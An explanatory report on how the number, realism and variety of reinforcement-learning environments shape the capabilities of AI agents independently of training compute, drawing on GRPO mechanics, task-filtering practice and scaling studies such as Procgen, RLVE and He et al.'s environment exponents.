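# Reinforcement-learning environments as a capability input that compute counts do not measure

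## What a training environment is and what a compute count measures

A reinforcement-learning environment is software in which an AI model can act and observe the effects of its actions. It may be a folder of code with a command line, a copy of a travel site, or a spreadsheet application. Developers use environments to train AI agents, which are language models that carry out work over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The model attempts a task, a program scores the result, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This is called agentic reinforcement learning, and it has become central to how the leading developers build their models.

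The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of arithmetic operations it took. That number does not account for environments, so a developer could double its stock of them, or replace crude ones with realistic ones, and still report the same count.

### One cycle of training

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. Their first example of what happens in a training environment is fixing bugs in a code repository, the folder that holds a program's source files and their history. For instance, a bug might cause one of the repository's automatic tests to fail.

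The developer freezes the repository at a version that still contains the bug and puts it on a virtual machine. The model receives a prompt with a description of the bug and an instruction to fix it. It replies with a command, such as one that lists the files. A program called the harness passes the command to the machine and returns the output as text, which is called an observation. The model reads the observation together with everything that came before and writes its next command. It might run the failing test, read the error message, change a line and run the test again. Once the model stops or reaches a limit on steps, a grader runs the full set of tests and gives a score, say 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. Training software then changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the commands in high-scoring attempts more likely. The cycle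 then repeats with the updated model on further tasks.

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from prompt to score. The pass rate is the share of a model's rollouts on a task that the grader accepts, so a model that repairs the bug in two of eight rollouts has a pass rate of 25%.

People in the field use "environment" and "task" loosely, but any attempt to count them depends on the difference. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment by its possible states, the actions open to the agent, and a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. In the repository, the state is the content of every file and process on the machine, the actions are the commands, and the operating system and programming language determine the transitions. A task adds a goal, which in practice means a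 prompt and a grader. If the developer asks the model to speed up a slow function in the same repository, with a timing script as the grader, that is a new task in the same environment. According to Barber and Denain, a copy of a spreadsheet application may support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment more often has just one, because setting up another repository is easy.

The harness is also a separate part. The same model can work on the same repository through different harnesses, which may offer it different tools or cut long outputs at different points. *Forge*, a training system that the Chinese AI company MiniMax built for its own agents, works with arbitrary harnesses, which MiniMax calls "scaffolds".

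The agent sees only the outputs of the commands it has run so far, not the whole state of the environment. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore formally describes the agent as choosing each action from the history of earlier observations, actions and rewards. Ordinary text data exists before anyone trains a model on it, whereas the model creates a rollout by acting, and what the rollout can contain depends on what there is to find in the environment. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) accordingly describes environments as producers of data, in a loop of task generation, execution and feedback.

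### How scores become changes in the weights

A single score of 1 is hard to interpret, because the model may have found a good approach or the bug may have been trivial. A training method therefore needs a baseline to judge each attempt against. The older standard method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), gets one by training a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict how well an attempt will go.

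Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the second model. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and has since become a common choice for training agents. The model makes several rollouts of the same task, and the average score of the group serves as the baseline. Each rollout then receives an "advantage", which is its score minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

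advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation

If the model tries to fix the bug eight times and succeeds twice, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each successful rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failed one about −0.58. Because the score comes only at the end, the software assigns a rollout's advantage to every token (a word or fragment of a word) in it. It then raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the probability of the rest, with a limit on how far one update can go. A pointless command in a successful rollout therefore gets the same advantage as the edit that fixed the bug.

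GRPO compares only attempts at the same prompt, so it often needs many attempts per prompt, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question. In the bug example, if all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every score equals the average and every advantage is zero. Barber and Denain explain that the model then gets no signal about which approach works better, although the attempts took just as much computation to produce.

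### From games to office work

Reinforcement learning is older than language models, and for most of its history the environments were toy problems, games and simulated machines. Luo and colleagues, who drew on more than 2,000 publications, begin with exercises such as GridWorld, where an agent moves between squares, and CartPole, where it balances a pole on a moving cart. Later environments included the Arcade Learning Environment (a collection of Atari video games) and MuJoCo (a physics simulator for robot-like bodies). Agents then mastered the board game Go and the strategy game StarCraft II. But they were often brittle, and an agent with superhuman scores on one benchmark could fail badly after a small change to its surroundings.

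Developers of language models first used reinforcement learning mainly to fit answers to human preferences, with few tools and little surrounding environment. The turn to checkable problems became public on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1, a model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and scored high enough on a qualifier for the Mathematical Olympiad to place among the top 500 US students. Barber and Denain date the present wave of environments from this model, whose training used mathematics and coding problems with verifiable answers. Mathematics problems barely need an environment, since a grader can compare the final answer with the correct one and the model need not use tools, but coding problems need at least a machine to run the code.

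During 2025 and 2026, the range of environments widened to include web browsing, tool use and office work, and a growing number of companies began to build and sell them. Barber and Denain's interviewees described tasks such as filing an expense report, updating customer records or making a pivot table, often inside copies of commercial software. Li and colleagues sorted the environments they surveyed in 2026 into eight categories, including graphical interfaces, web research, code, tools and specialised professional fields. When MiniMax released M2.5 in February 2026, it reported training the model in "hundreds of thousands of complex real-world environments" and advertised the results in coding, tool use, search and office work.

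### What a FLOP count measures

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. This total is different from a chip's speed, which is the number of operations it performs per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip with a speed of 312 trillion operations per second. A week at that speed comes to about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

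This total became the standard measure largely because of research on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and found that the loss, a measure of prediction error, fell along smooth power laws as the number of parameters, the amount of text or the compute grew. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, its weights.) With enough data, for instance, doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 more models and fitted the formula

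L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, and the other letters are constants that the team estimated from the runs. Training compute is about 6ND FLOP. The team's best-known model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

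This formula measures data only by the number of tokens. That was a reasonable simplification for pretraining experiments because the runs being compared could draw on the same large corpus, so a token in one run was much like a token in another.

The measure has also succeeded for practical reasons. Heim and Koessler point out that compute correlates with capability, costs little to calculate, and can be estimated before training begins. An outside party such as a cloud provider can also verify it without learning the developer's secrets. Even when a developer publishes nothing, outsiders can often work out a rough figure from the chips and the training time, or from the size of the model and its data, using the methods in Epoch AI's *Estimation*. However, Heim and Koessler call compute an imperfect proxy for risk. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*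 (2026) describes pretraining compute as the resource that developers report most consistently, but notes that finished models with similar compute differ substantially in their benchmark scores.

### The same compute in different environments

Nearly the same arithmetic applies to reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates the compute of a GRPO run from the size of the model and the number of tokens it generates and learns from. A thousand tokens therefore add the same amount to the total whether they come from a careful copy of a company's accounting system, a broken copy, or a bug that the model already fixes every time.

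Two developers can thus use the same number of FLOP to train on different sets of environments. Does the difference affect what their models can do, and can anyone outside the two companies detect it?

*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares two training runs of Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters. The runs used the same number of tokens and FLOP but divided the data budget differently between environments, tasks and repeated rollouts of the same task. The resulting models' success rates differed by 14 percentage points, so equal compute does not guarantee equal results. The comparison cannot show how much of the gap came from the environments, because the number of tasks, the number of rollouts per task and the detail of the scoring could also differ. Frontier models are also far larger than Qwen3-8B, so the gap could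 be different for them.

Outsiders have much less information about environments than about chips. Barber and Denain describe a market "largely behind closed doors". A published total such as MiniMax's helps only a little, because it doesn't show how closely the environments resemble real software or how many are near-copies of each other.

A developer can change the number, realism or variety of training environments without changing the other two. Realism is how closely an environment behaves like the thing it stands for. A real repository, for example, has outdated documentation and awkward dependencies that a toy program may lack. Similarly, Huang and colleagues describe agents that learn from static pictures of web pages and then fail when a pop-up window appears. Variety is how much the environments differ from one another. A program could generate ten thousand small repositories from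 one template, which would greatly increase the number of environments but add very little variety. The abstract of the *Workshop on Scaling Environments for Agents*, held in 2025 at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, lists the structure, fidelity and diversity of environments alongside model size, data and compute as things for developers to scale.

He and colleagues distinguish three degrees of variety: changes of content, of structure and of world. A different bug in the same repository is new content. A different format for the test program's results, or a change in how the agent's tools behave, is new structure. A different repository, with its own files and history, is a new world. By their definition, a different bug alone does not make a new environment, so two laboratories with identical collections could publish very different totals depending on which changes each counts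 as making a new environment.

Even access to the collection of environments would not be enough to assess it fully. Li and colleagues report that researchers have workable methods for checking whether an environment functions correctly, but have done far less work on evaluating its diversity, complexity or fidelity.

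## Why reinforcement learning runs short of useful tasks

A developer with a fixed stock of environments can always use more compute by running more rollouts per task or repeating the same tasks, but the extra compute tends to improve the model less and less. The training method compares successful and failed attempts at a task, so the model learns nothing from tasks it always or never solves, and the share it always solves grows as it improves. The model can also learn the peculiarities of the few settings it has practised in, which raises its training scores without improving its skill elsewhere.

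### When every rollout gets the same score

Suppose a model has a pass rate of p on some task and makes G independent rollouts of it, each with a score of 0 or 1. All of them succeed with probability p^G, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The group contains both successes and failures, and therefore gives GRPO something to learn from, with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

The table gives this probability for a range of pass rates and group sizes.

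| Pass rate | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 3% | 12% |
| 2% | 15% | 28% | 73% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 70% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 90% | 57% | 81% | over 99% |
| 99% | 8% | 15% | 47% |

If the model solves a task 2% of the time, every attempt fails in about 85% of groups of eight attempts, and the model learns nothing from those groups. Groups of 64 raise the chance of getting both successes and failures from 15% to 73%, but they take eight times as much compute. A task with a 99% pass rate is even less useful, because only about 8% of groups of eight have mixed results.

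A developer can thus make up for a shortage of suitable tasks with larger groups, though this uses rollouts less efficiently. Splitting the same 64 rollouts evenly among eight different tasks with a 2% pass rate would produce 1.2 mixed groups on average instead of 0.73. The choice between larger groups and more tasks matters much less for tasks of medium difficulty. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) varied the group size between 8 and 32 in mathematics training, using fewer problems per step when the groups were larger, and got nearly the same results each time.

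Training is meant to raise pass rates, so they change as it proceeds. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) studied this in a deliberately simple case, training an open model with 7 billion parameters to sort lists of numbers. When all the lists came from the two easiest difficulty levels, the share of problems with mixed results eventually fell to zero and learning stopped. When the lists came from a hundred levels, the share stayed above zero but was low, because most problems were far too hard for the model at the time. They found the same pattern with multiplication.

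Large and varied collections of problems also stop producing much improvement. ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small open model, had trained for more than 20,000 GPU-hours on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, logic and other fields, until its performance levelled off. A further 3,600 GPU-hours on the same problems raised its average score on six benchmarks by only 0.49 percentage points. Zeng and colleagues got a gain of 3.37 points from about 1,100 GPU-hours on a new set of environments, so the model had not reached the limit of what it could learn.

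### Which tasks builders keep

Environment builders therefore try to sell tasks that the customer's model solves only occasionally. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a minimum pass rate of around 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts, partly because a task with no successes may be impossible. For instance, the prompt may leave out something the grader checks. One founder would accept such a task only if a person had solved it without seeing the answer.

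A good collection also needs a spread of difficulty. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, so that the tasks at 0% become learnable as the model improves on the others. Once a task reaches a pass rate of about 70%, a developer might discard it, probably because the same rollouts would teach the model more on a harder task. A lack of signal is a less likely reason, since by the formula such a task still gives mixed results in 94% of groups of eight.

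During training, software can also remove groups that turn out to be uniform. The simplest method drops them, which leaves a smaller batch to learn from. Another method, dynamic sampling, keeps drawing new tasks until the batch is full. Khatri and colleagues found that the simple method led to a higher final pass rate than leaving the uniform groups in. Permanently removing any problem that the model had come to solve at least 90% of the time also raised the final pass rate, since problems that become easy usually stay easy.

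Filtering does not make a stock of tasks last longer. By the time the software discards a group of rollouts, the developer has already used compute on it and must find another task to replace it. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a family of models from the Chinese electronics company, gives the number of tasks to attempt as the number of groups wanted divided by the share of groups that pass the filter. If a quarter of the groups from a source have mixed results, the system must attempt 400 tasks to get 100 useful ones.

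Easy tasks can still provide some training signal if the grader distinguishes between passing solutions. For part of its coding collection, Xiaomi had an agent compare several solutions to each task and write criteria for good code and good working habits. In training, a second agent scored each rollout against these criteria, and the software multiplied that score by the usual test score of 0 or 1. Eight rollouts that all pass the tests can therefore receive eight different scores. The method doesn't help with tasks that are too hard, because a failed rollout still gets zero. The grading also takes extra compute.

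### Learning the levels instead of the game

Even if every group has mixed results, a model may learn something of little use elsewhere. The clearest early evidence comes from video games, where researchers could generate as many levels as they wanted and hold everything else constant.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a simple platform game called CoinRun, in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and collects a coin at the right. They trained nine agents for 256 million time steps each. Eight trained on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and the ninth got a new random level every time, about 2 million in all. They then tested each agent on levels it had never seen.

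Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. The gap was still noticeable at 16,000 levels, and the agent with unlimited levels did best of all. Agents needed a surprisingly large number of levels to generalize, given that the game had one goal and one set of rules, and its levels differed only in content, as the previous section uses the term.

The team repeated the test on a wider range of games a year later. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games with randomly generated levels. Agents trained for 200 million time steps each needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their scores on familiar and new levels. In many of the games, once the set of training levels was large enough, adding more even improved scores on the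 training levels. The team's explanation is that a varied set contains easier and harder levels, which act as a curriculum, and that skills from one level begin to help on others.

They also trained agents on a single fixed sequence of levels, much as researchers had long done with Atari games. The agents became competent at the first several levels, and their training scores improved steadily. But tests with the levels in random order showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

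In CoinRun, a different network design, random changes to the images and some randomness in the agent's actions also narrowed the gap. In Procgen, larger networks did better on new levels. The number of levels an agent needs therefore depends on the model and the training method, so the figures from these small networks do not apply to language models.

DeepMind's XLand varied the goals of the game as well as the levels. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) generated three-dimensional landscapes with movable objects and up to three players. They built goals from simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. After training on about 700,000 games, the agent could score in every test task that a person could solve, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag that it had never played.

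Ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed mixture of these tasks failed despite their enormous variety. The system had to keep generating new tasks in response to the agent's performance. A follow-up, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), instead drew a large pool of tasks in advance, but still relied on a curriculum to select which ones the agent practised. Variety and suitable difficulty thus seem to be separate requirements, both of which were necessary for training in XLand.

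Language models begin reinforcement learning with broad knowledge from pretraining, so they are less likely to fail as completely as an agent that has memorised a few levels. But they can still pick up habits that suit only their training software. Xiaomi worried that a model trained in one harness would tie its way of working to that harness, so it trained on four simple harnesses of its own and tested on three others, including the coding tools Codex and Claude Code. The average pass rate on the unfamiliar harnesses rose from about 50% to 66% over the run. This is good evidence that skill carried over, although it does not show how much worse a model trained in a single harness would have done.

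In *EnvSched*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to address both problems with software that chooses the tasks for each training step. They had 2,550 tasks in 51 environments, and each step used 64 tasks with eight rollouts each. The software filled half of each batch with the tasks whose scores it predicted would vary most, based on earlier rollouts of the same and similar tasks. It filled the other half from environments and tasks little used in training so far.

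With the method, Qwen3-8B averaged 48.81 on three tests of tool use after 40 training steps. This was higher than any score it reached in 120 steps with randomly chosen tasks and the same number of rollouts per step. Neither half of the method was sufficient on its own.

Even with better selection, the supply of useful tasks was limited. Qwen3-8B's score on one of the tests, BFCL-v3, rose only from 37.7 to 37.9 between step 40 and step 200, although the software had by then chosen each task about five times on average. A larger model with 30 billion parameters went from 35.0 to 37.8 over the same interval, so tasks that no longer improve one model much may still improve another.

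### How many tasks a large run needs

Each step of Xiaomi's main training run used 1,568 prompts with 16 rollouts each, or about 25,000 rollouts. They came to between 2.7 and 3.7 billion tokens. The number of different tasks that such a run needs depends on how long it lasts, how many groups the filter rejects and how often a task can return:

tasks needed = (steps × groups per step) / (share of groups kept × uses per task)

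The report includes a timeline of 30 steps, which at 1,568 groups per step makes about 47,000 groups. If half of all groups have mixed results, getting 47,000 that do takes about 94,000 groups. If each task can be used four times before the model has learned what it can from it, the run needs about 23,500 distinct tasks. A run of 300 steps would need 235,000 on the same assumptions.

The assumptions that half the groups are kept and each task is used four times are only illustrative, but no plausible values would make the requirement small. Xiaomi released about 7,000 training tasks in coding, cybersecurity, office work and web design along with the models. If half the groups passed the filter, the main run would go through all these tasks in a little over two steps.

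Mathematics has allowed much more repetition. Khatri and colleagues trained on about 53,000 problems, usually 48 per step, and used extra compute to repeat the set. Their longest run lasted 7,400 steps, so the model went through the set at least about seven times, and it was still improving late in the run. It is unclear whether coding or office tasks could usefully be repeated as often, since a model might memorize the details of a particular repository.

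Compute for reinforcement learning has also grown quickly. OpenAI reported using more than ten times as much for o3 as for o1. A developer can use the extra compute for larger models, larger groups or longer rollouts, so it does not necessarily need ten times as many tasks. Xiaomi's rollouts averaged roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, while most in the mathematics experiments had a limit of about 16,000. One long coding task can therefore use as much compute as many mathematics problems. Demand for tasks probably grows more slowly than compute, but each task has to be longer and harder, and so takes more work to build.

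### Environments that adjust their own difficulty

A developer can also make a stock of tasks last longer by using a program to generate new problems as the model improves. The *RLVE* environments work this way. Each one has a prompt template, a generator that fills it with a random problem at a chosen difficulty, and a program that checks the answer. In the sorting environment, for example, a higher difficulty means a longer list.

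Training starts at difficulty level 0. For every new problem, the software picks a level at random from the current range. It counts the model's successes at the top level, and if the success rate is at least 90% after enough rollouts, it raises the top level by one and restarts the count. Once the range is wider than a set limit, the software also raises the bottom level, so the model stops seeing the easiest problems. When a model trains in many environments at once, each has its own range.

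The separate ranges were important. After 400 steps of training in 256 environments, the top level reached varied from 0 to 12 across environments. Zeng and colleagues then trained the same models with a fixed range of 0 to 20 in every environment. This range covered every level the adaptive version had used, but the results were consistently worse. Level 5 may be trivial in one environment and out of reach in another, and a developer could not practically set hundreds of ranges by hand in advance.

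The method needs problems that a program can make harder in small steps and check reliably. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. For a calculus problem, the generator can start with a function, differentiate it and give the model the derivative to work back from, so the environment never has to solve the problem itself. A Sudoku generator can similarly start with a completed grid and remove numbers.

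The difficulty of real software tasks is rarely so easy to adjust. A company's accounting system does not come in gradually harder versions, and making a bug harder takes more than making it longer. Xiaomi did something similar for long coding tasks by having agents add requirements and dependencies between components, but every such change also needs new tests. Zeng's team wrote all 400 of their environments by hand after trying leading language models, which had trouble producing clear prompts, varied problems and robust checkers.

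Adaptive difficulty also addresses only one of the two limits. A sorting environment can supply endless suitable problems, but the model still practises only sorting. In the *RLVE* experiments, models trained in a single environment did worse on held-out environments than models trained in many, even though one environment could generate unlimited data.

### What studies of compute scaling hold fixed

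If a stock of tasks can run out, how performance changes with compute should depend on that stock. The best-known studies of this relationship in reinforcement learning do not test whether it does, because they keep the source of data constant.

Khatri and colleagues fitted their training runs to an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after an amount of compute C, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. The curve fit well enough that the team could use the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run to forecast its results up to 100,000.

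They say the equation holds for a fixed model and fixed training data. They measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems held out from the same collection, so the curve mainly describes progress on one kind of problem. The model also improved on a separate mathematics competition, and a run that combined mathematics and code gave similarly regular curves. But they did not test whether changing the number of problems would move the ceiling, and they list the amount of training data among the questions for future work.

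A run can level off because of its data, its model or its training method, and the cause cannot be identified from the curve alone. A ceiling therefore does not necessarily mean that the problems have run out. A larger model reached a higher ceiling on the same kind of training, and in one comparison, changing the numerical precision in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

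Many runs may also end before they approach any ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that the curve usually flattens only late in training, beyond the reach of most developers with limited compute. Before that point, a simpler law in which the pass rate rises by a constant amount each time compute doubles works about as well. Both laws gave reliable forecasts up to about twice the compute in mathematics, but were less reliable in coding and planning. A shortage of tasks may thus never become the main problem for an academic laboratory with a small budget, but a company that trains for months is much more likely to face it.

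In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, a Google DeepMind study, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents on games, where training data is practically unlimited. They used Starpilot, one of the Procgen games, and Craftax, a game of exploration and survival. They treated total compute as the compute per frame multiplied by the number of frames, and worked out how best to divide a budget between a larger network and more frames. Their largest Craftax run used 10¹⁹ FLOP and 135 billion frames, and scored 54.0%, compared with a previous best of 20.6%.

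"Data" in this study means frames from one game at a time. The game generates endless new layouts, but its rules and goals stay the same. The results therefore show how far compute can go in a single rich environment, but not what would happen if the agent had ten or a hundred such games, or only a few hundred layouts.

The details of an environment can change how performance scales with compute. As both received more compute in Craftax, a smaller network overtook a larger one for part of the range before the larger one regained the lead. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to a rule of the game that leaves the entrance to the second level open from the start, so players can reach it without fighting. Agents first learned to fight, which is easier, and then largely stopped fighting when they learned to find the entrance. The team concludes that a single scaling law may not hold for all reinforcement-learning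 environments.

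## Experiments that vary the number of environments

A direct way to test whether environments matter separately from compute is to train the same model several times with the same amount of compute, changing only the number of environments. One group has done this over a wide range of environment counts. Others have compared small and large collections of environments with looser control of compute, or none. Models trained in more environments generally did better on tests they had not trained for, though the gains usually shrank as the number of environments grew.

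### Varying environments while compute stays the same

He et al. separately varied the number of environments, tasks, and rollouts of the same task to see what a developer gains from increasing each. They trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, mostly with GRPO and eight rollouts per group.

Most of their runs used mathematics problems that the model could solve with a Python tool. Each environment was a version of the server that ran the Python code. For example, one version kept variables between calls and another discarded them. One would not load a common numerical library, and another cut off its output after 200 characters, so the model had to request long results in pieces. The team wrote the problems, which were the tasks, without reference to a particular server, so each problem could run on many of them (41 on average). This let the team change the number of environments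 while keeping the same 10,240 tasks.

The runs used 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 environments, and each larger set contained the smaller ones. Every run had 256,000 pairings of a task with an environment, eight rollouts of each pairing, and 1,000 updates to the weights. The model visited each environment 32,000 times in the run with 8 environments and 1,000 times in the run with 256. The number of tokens grew by less than 4%, from 5.18 to 5.38 billion, and the FLOP count stayed within 2% of the average, so an outsider could hardly have told these two runs apart from the compute figures alone.

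The team then varied the number of tasks from 320 to 10,240, again with nearly constant compute. They also varied the number of rollouts per pairing from 1 to 32, which did change compute, because 32 times as many rollouts produce about 32 times as many tokens. This gave extra rollouts an advantage in the comparison with extra environments and tasks.

### What the exponents mean

To compare the three inputs, He and colleagues converted each success rate on the held-out test problems into a loss:

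L = −log(success rate)

The logarithm is the natural one, so a success rate of 100% gives a loss of 0, 50% gives 0.69 and 10% gives 2.30. They then fitted the law

L = K · D^(−α) + L∞

D is the amount of the input they varied. L∞ is the loss that would remain if D were unlimited, and K sets the size of the part that can still be removed. The exponent α determines how fast that part shrinks as D grows. The formula has the same form as the pretraining law of Hoffmann and colleagues, with the number of environments, tasks or rollouts in place of the number of tokens.

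For the 8-billion-parameter model, the exponent was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for rollouts. Doubling the number of environments therefore removes about 25% of the reducible loss, doubling the tasks removes 16%, and doubling the rollouts removes 7%.

Suppose a model has a loss of 1.0, which corresponds to a success rate of about 37%, and half of this loss is reducible. With eight times as many environments, the reducible half falls to 0.5 × 8^(−0.41), or about 0.21. The total loss is then 0.71, and the success rate rises to 49%. Eight times as many tasks would raise it to about 45%. Eight times as many rollouts would raise it only to about 41%, and would also take about eight times the compute. When the team adjusted the comparison so that every run used the same number of FLOP, the exponent for rollouts fell further, to 0.07, while the exponents for environments and tasks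 barely changed.

The exponent was larger for environments (0.35 to 0.46) than for tasks (0.21 to 0.28) in all 21 combinations of model, training method and type of work tested. These included software repair, websites, apps and web search, as well as two models from outside the Qwen3 family and training with PPO.

The choice of environments seems to have affected the main result little. When the team drew three separate random sets at each size, instead of adding to the same set, the exponent for environments changed only from 0.41 to 0.40.

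### New worlds and new structures

All the environments in the mathematics runs were versions of one Python server. They were different structures within a single world, so the figure of 0.41 gives no information about new worlds, such as unfamiliar repositories or apps.

To separate the two, He and colleagues fixed the total at 64 environments and varied the number of repositories and structures the model practised in. The splits ranged from one repository with 64 structures to eight repositories with eight structures each. The structures differed in such things as the test program and the editing tools. Compute, rollouts, updates and the number of distinct tasks stayed the same. The table gives the success rates in percent.

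| | 1 world, 64 structures | 2 worlds, 32 structures each | 4 worlds, 16 structures each | 8 worlds, 8 structures each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repositories | 18.0 | 22.4 | 25.2 | 26.1 |
| Apps | 28.1 | 32.8 | 35.6 | 36.5 |
| Websites | 24.0 | 28.5 | 31.3 | – |

None of the repositories in the software test had appeared in training, and the app test required apps that the model had not seen. Moving from one repository to eight raised success by about eight percentage points with no increase in environments, tasks or FLOP. This gain is stronger evidence than the exponents because it does not depend on the choice of curve. The website results are less convincing because the test tasks came from the same five sites as the training tasks, so a model trained on more sites had also trained on more of the sites in the test.

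A fit to these results gave an exponent of 0.44 for new worlds and 0.28 for new structures within a world. The second figure is close to the exponent for tasks, so once a developer has a repository, configuring it in another way seems to help about as much as writing more tasks for it. Changing only the content had almost no effect. In the mathematics runs, adding new random starting conditions to a fixed structure gave an exponent of only 0.07.

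New structures were worth more in mathematics, at 0.41, than in the other kinds of work. He and colleagues suggest this is because the mathematics environments all belong to the same world, so all the variety has to come from the structures.

The gains from new worlds also shrank quickly. Going from four repositories to eight added only 0.9 points. The design caused part of that slowdown, because each time the number of repositories doubled, the number of structures in each one halved. These comparisons included at most 11 repositories, eight apps or four websites, so the figure of 0.44 is a weak basis for predicting the effect of a thousand new repositories.

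### When extra tasks add little

In the law above, the effect of each input is independent of the others. When He and colleagues varied the numbers of environments and tasks together, they found that this did not hold with few environments, where adding tasks gave almost no improvement. A likely reason is that the model soon learns how a handful of tool servers behave, and each further task exercises the same commands and kinds of response.

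They accounted for this with an extra term in the predicted loss:

−0.18 · (environments × tasks)^(−0.21)

The term lowers the predicted loss by an amount that shrinks as the number of environments or tasks grows. Adding tasks therefore reduces the term's effect, which offsets part of the benefit of having more tasks, especially when environments are scarce. The formula explained 98% of the variation in the results with the term and 93% without it.

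The effect weakens well before a collection becomes large. When the team ran the experiments with a quarter of the usual amounts, using 64 environments instead of 256, the exponent for tasks fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The warning therefore applies mainly to developers who commission thousands of tasks for a few pieces of software. Outsiders can learn little from a published number of tasks unless they also know the number of environments.

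The two runs described earlier used equal compute but ended 14 points apart. This shows how much the way a budget is divided can matter overall, although the runs differed in more than their environments. They were tested on apps, household tasks in a text game, online shopping and mathematics.

He and colleagues later compared three plans for allocating a budget. The first followed their fitted laws and so put much of the budget into environments, the second treated the three inputs as interchangeable, and the third put nearly everything into rollouts. At small budgets, the plans' success rates were within about a percentage point of each other. At the largest budget, 32 times the smallest, they were 51.3%, 47.3% and 42.9%, respectively. The team had predicted 51.7% for the first plan from runs that used at most a quarter of that budget.

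This comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of environments, because the plans could differ in model size and the budget covered generating the data. Still, the gap between the plans widened as the budget grew. If that continued at larger scales, two developers with equal compute could get increasingly different results.

### Larger collections

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) created 1,978 environments in *Agent-World*, whereas He and colleagues had at most a few hundred. AI agents searched the web for data on topics drawn from real software services, built a database for each topic and wrote tools to operate it. The environments had 19,822 tools in total.

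Researchers trained models with 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and all 1,978 environments, then tested them on operating a database, searching the web, making tool calls over several turns, and handling airline customer service. The average score was 18.4% with no environments and 38.5% with the full set. The score rose sharply as the number of environments increased from 10 to 100 and again from 100 to 500, then more slowly.

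The 20-point increase overstates the effect of the number of environments. About half of it came from the web-search test, where the score rose from 7.0% to 47.0%. The starting score of 18.4% also matches Qwen3-8B's average before any of the team's training. In their standard procedure, the model imitates 40,000 demonstrations generated with a stronger model before it begins reinforcement learning. The first step of the curve, from no environments to ten, therefore probably includes the benefit of those demonstrations. The later steps are better evidence, but Dong and colleagues do not report holding compute or the number of tasks constant across them, so a model with more environments may simply have trained on more data.

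Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ENVFACTORY*, used a much smaller collection of 85 environments from seven fields, including finance, travel and office work. They drew random subsets of 50 and 75 and trained models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on each, using the same procedure. All three models did better on a test of multi-turn tool use as the number of environments grew.

Going from 50 to 75 environments produced a larger gain than going from 75 to 85, but the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10. The team interprets the smaller second gain as a sign of diminishing returns, perhaps because the later environments overlapped with earlier ones. However, under a law with He and colleagues' exponent of 0.41, the first step would produce three to four times the gain of the second without any unusual overlap. The team also does not report using equal compute for each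 subset. Since training examples belong to particular environments, the smaller subsets presumably had fewer examples too.

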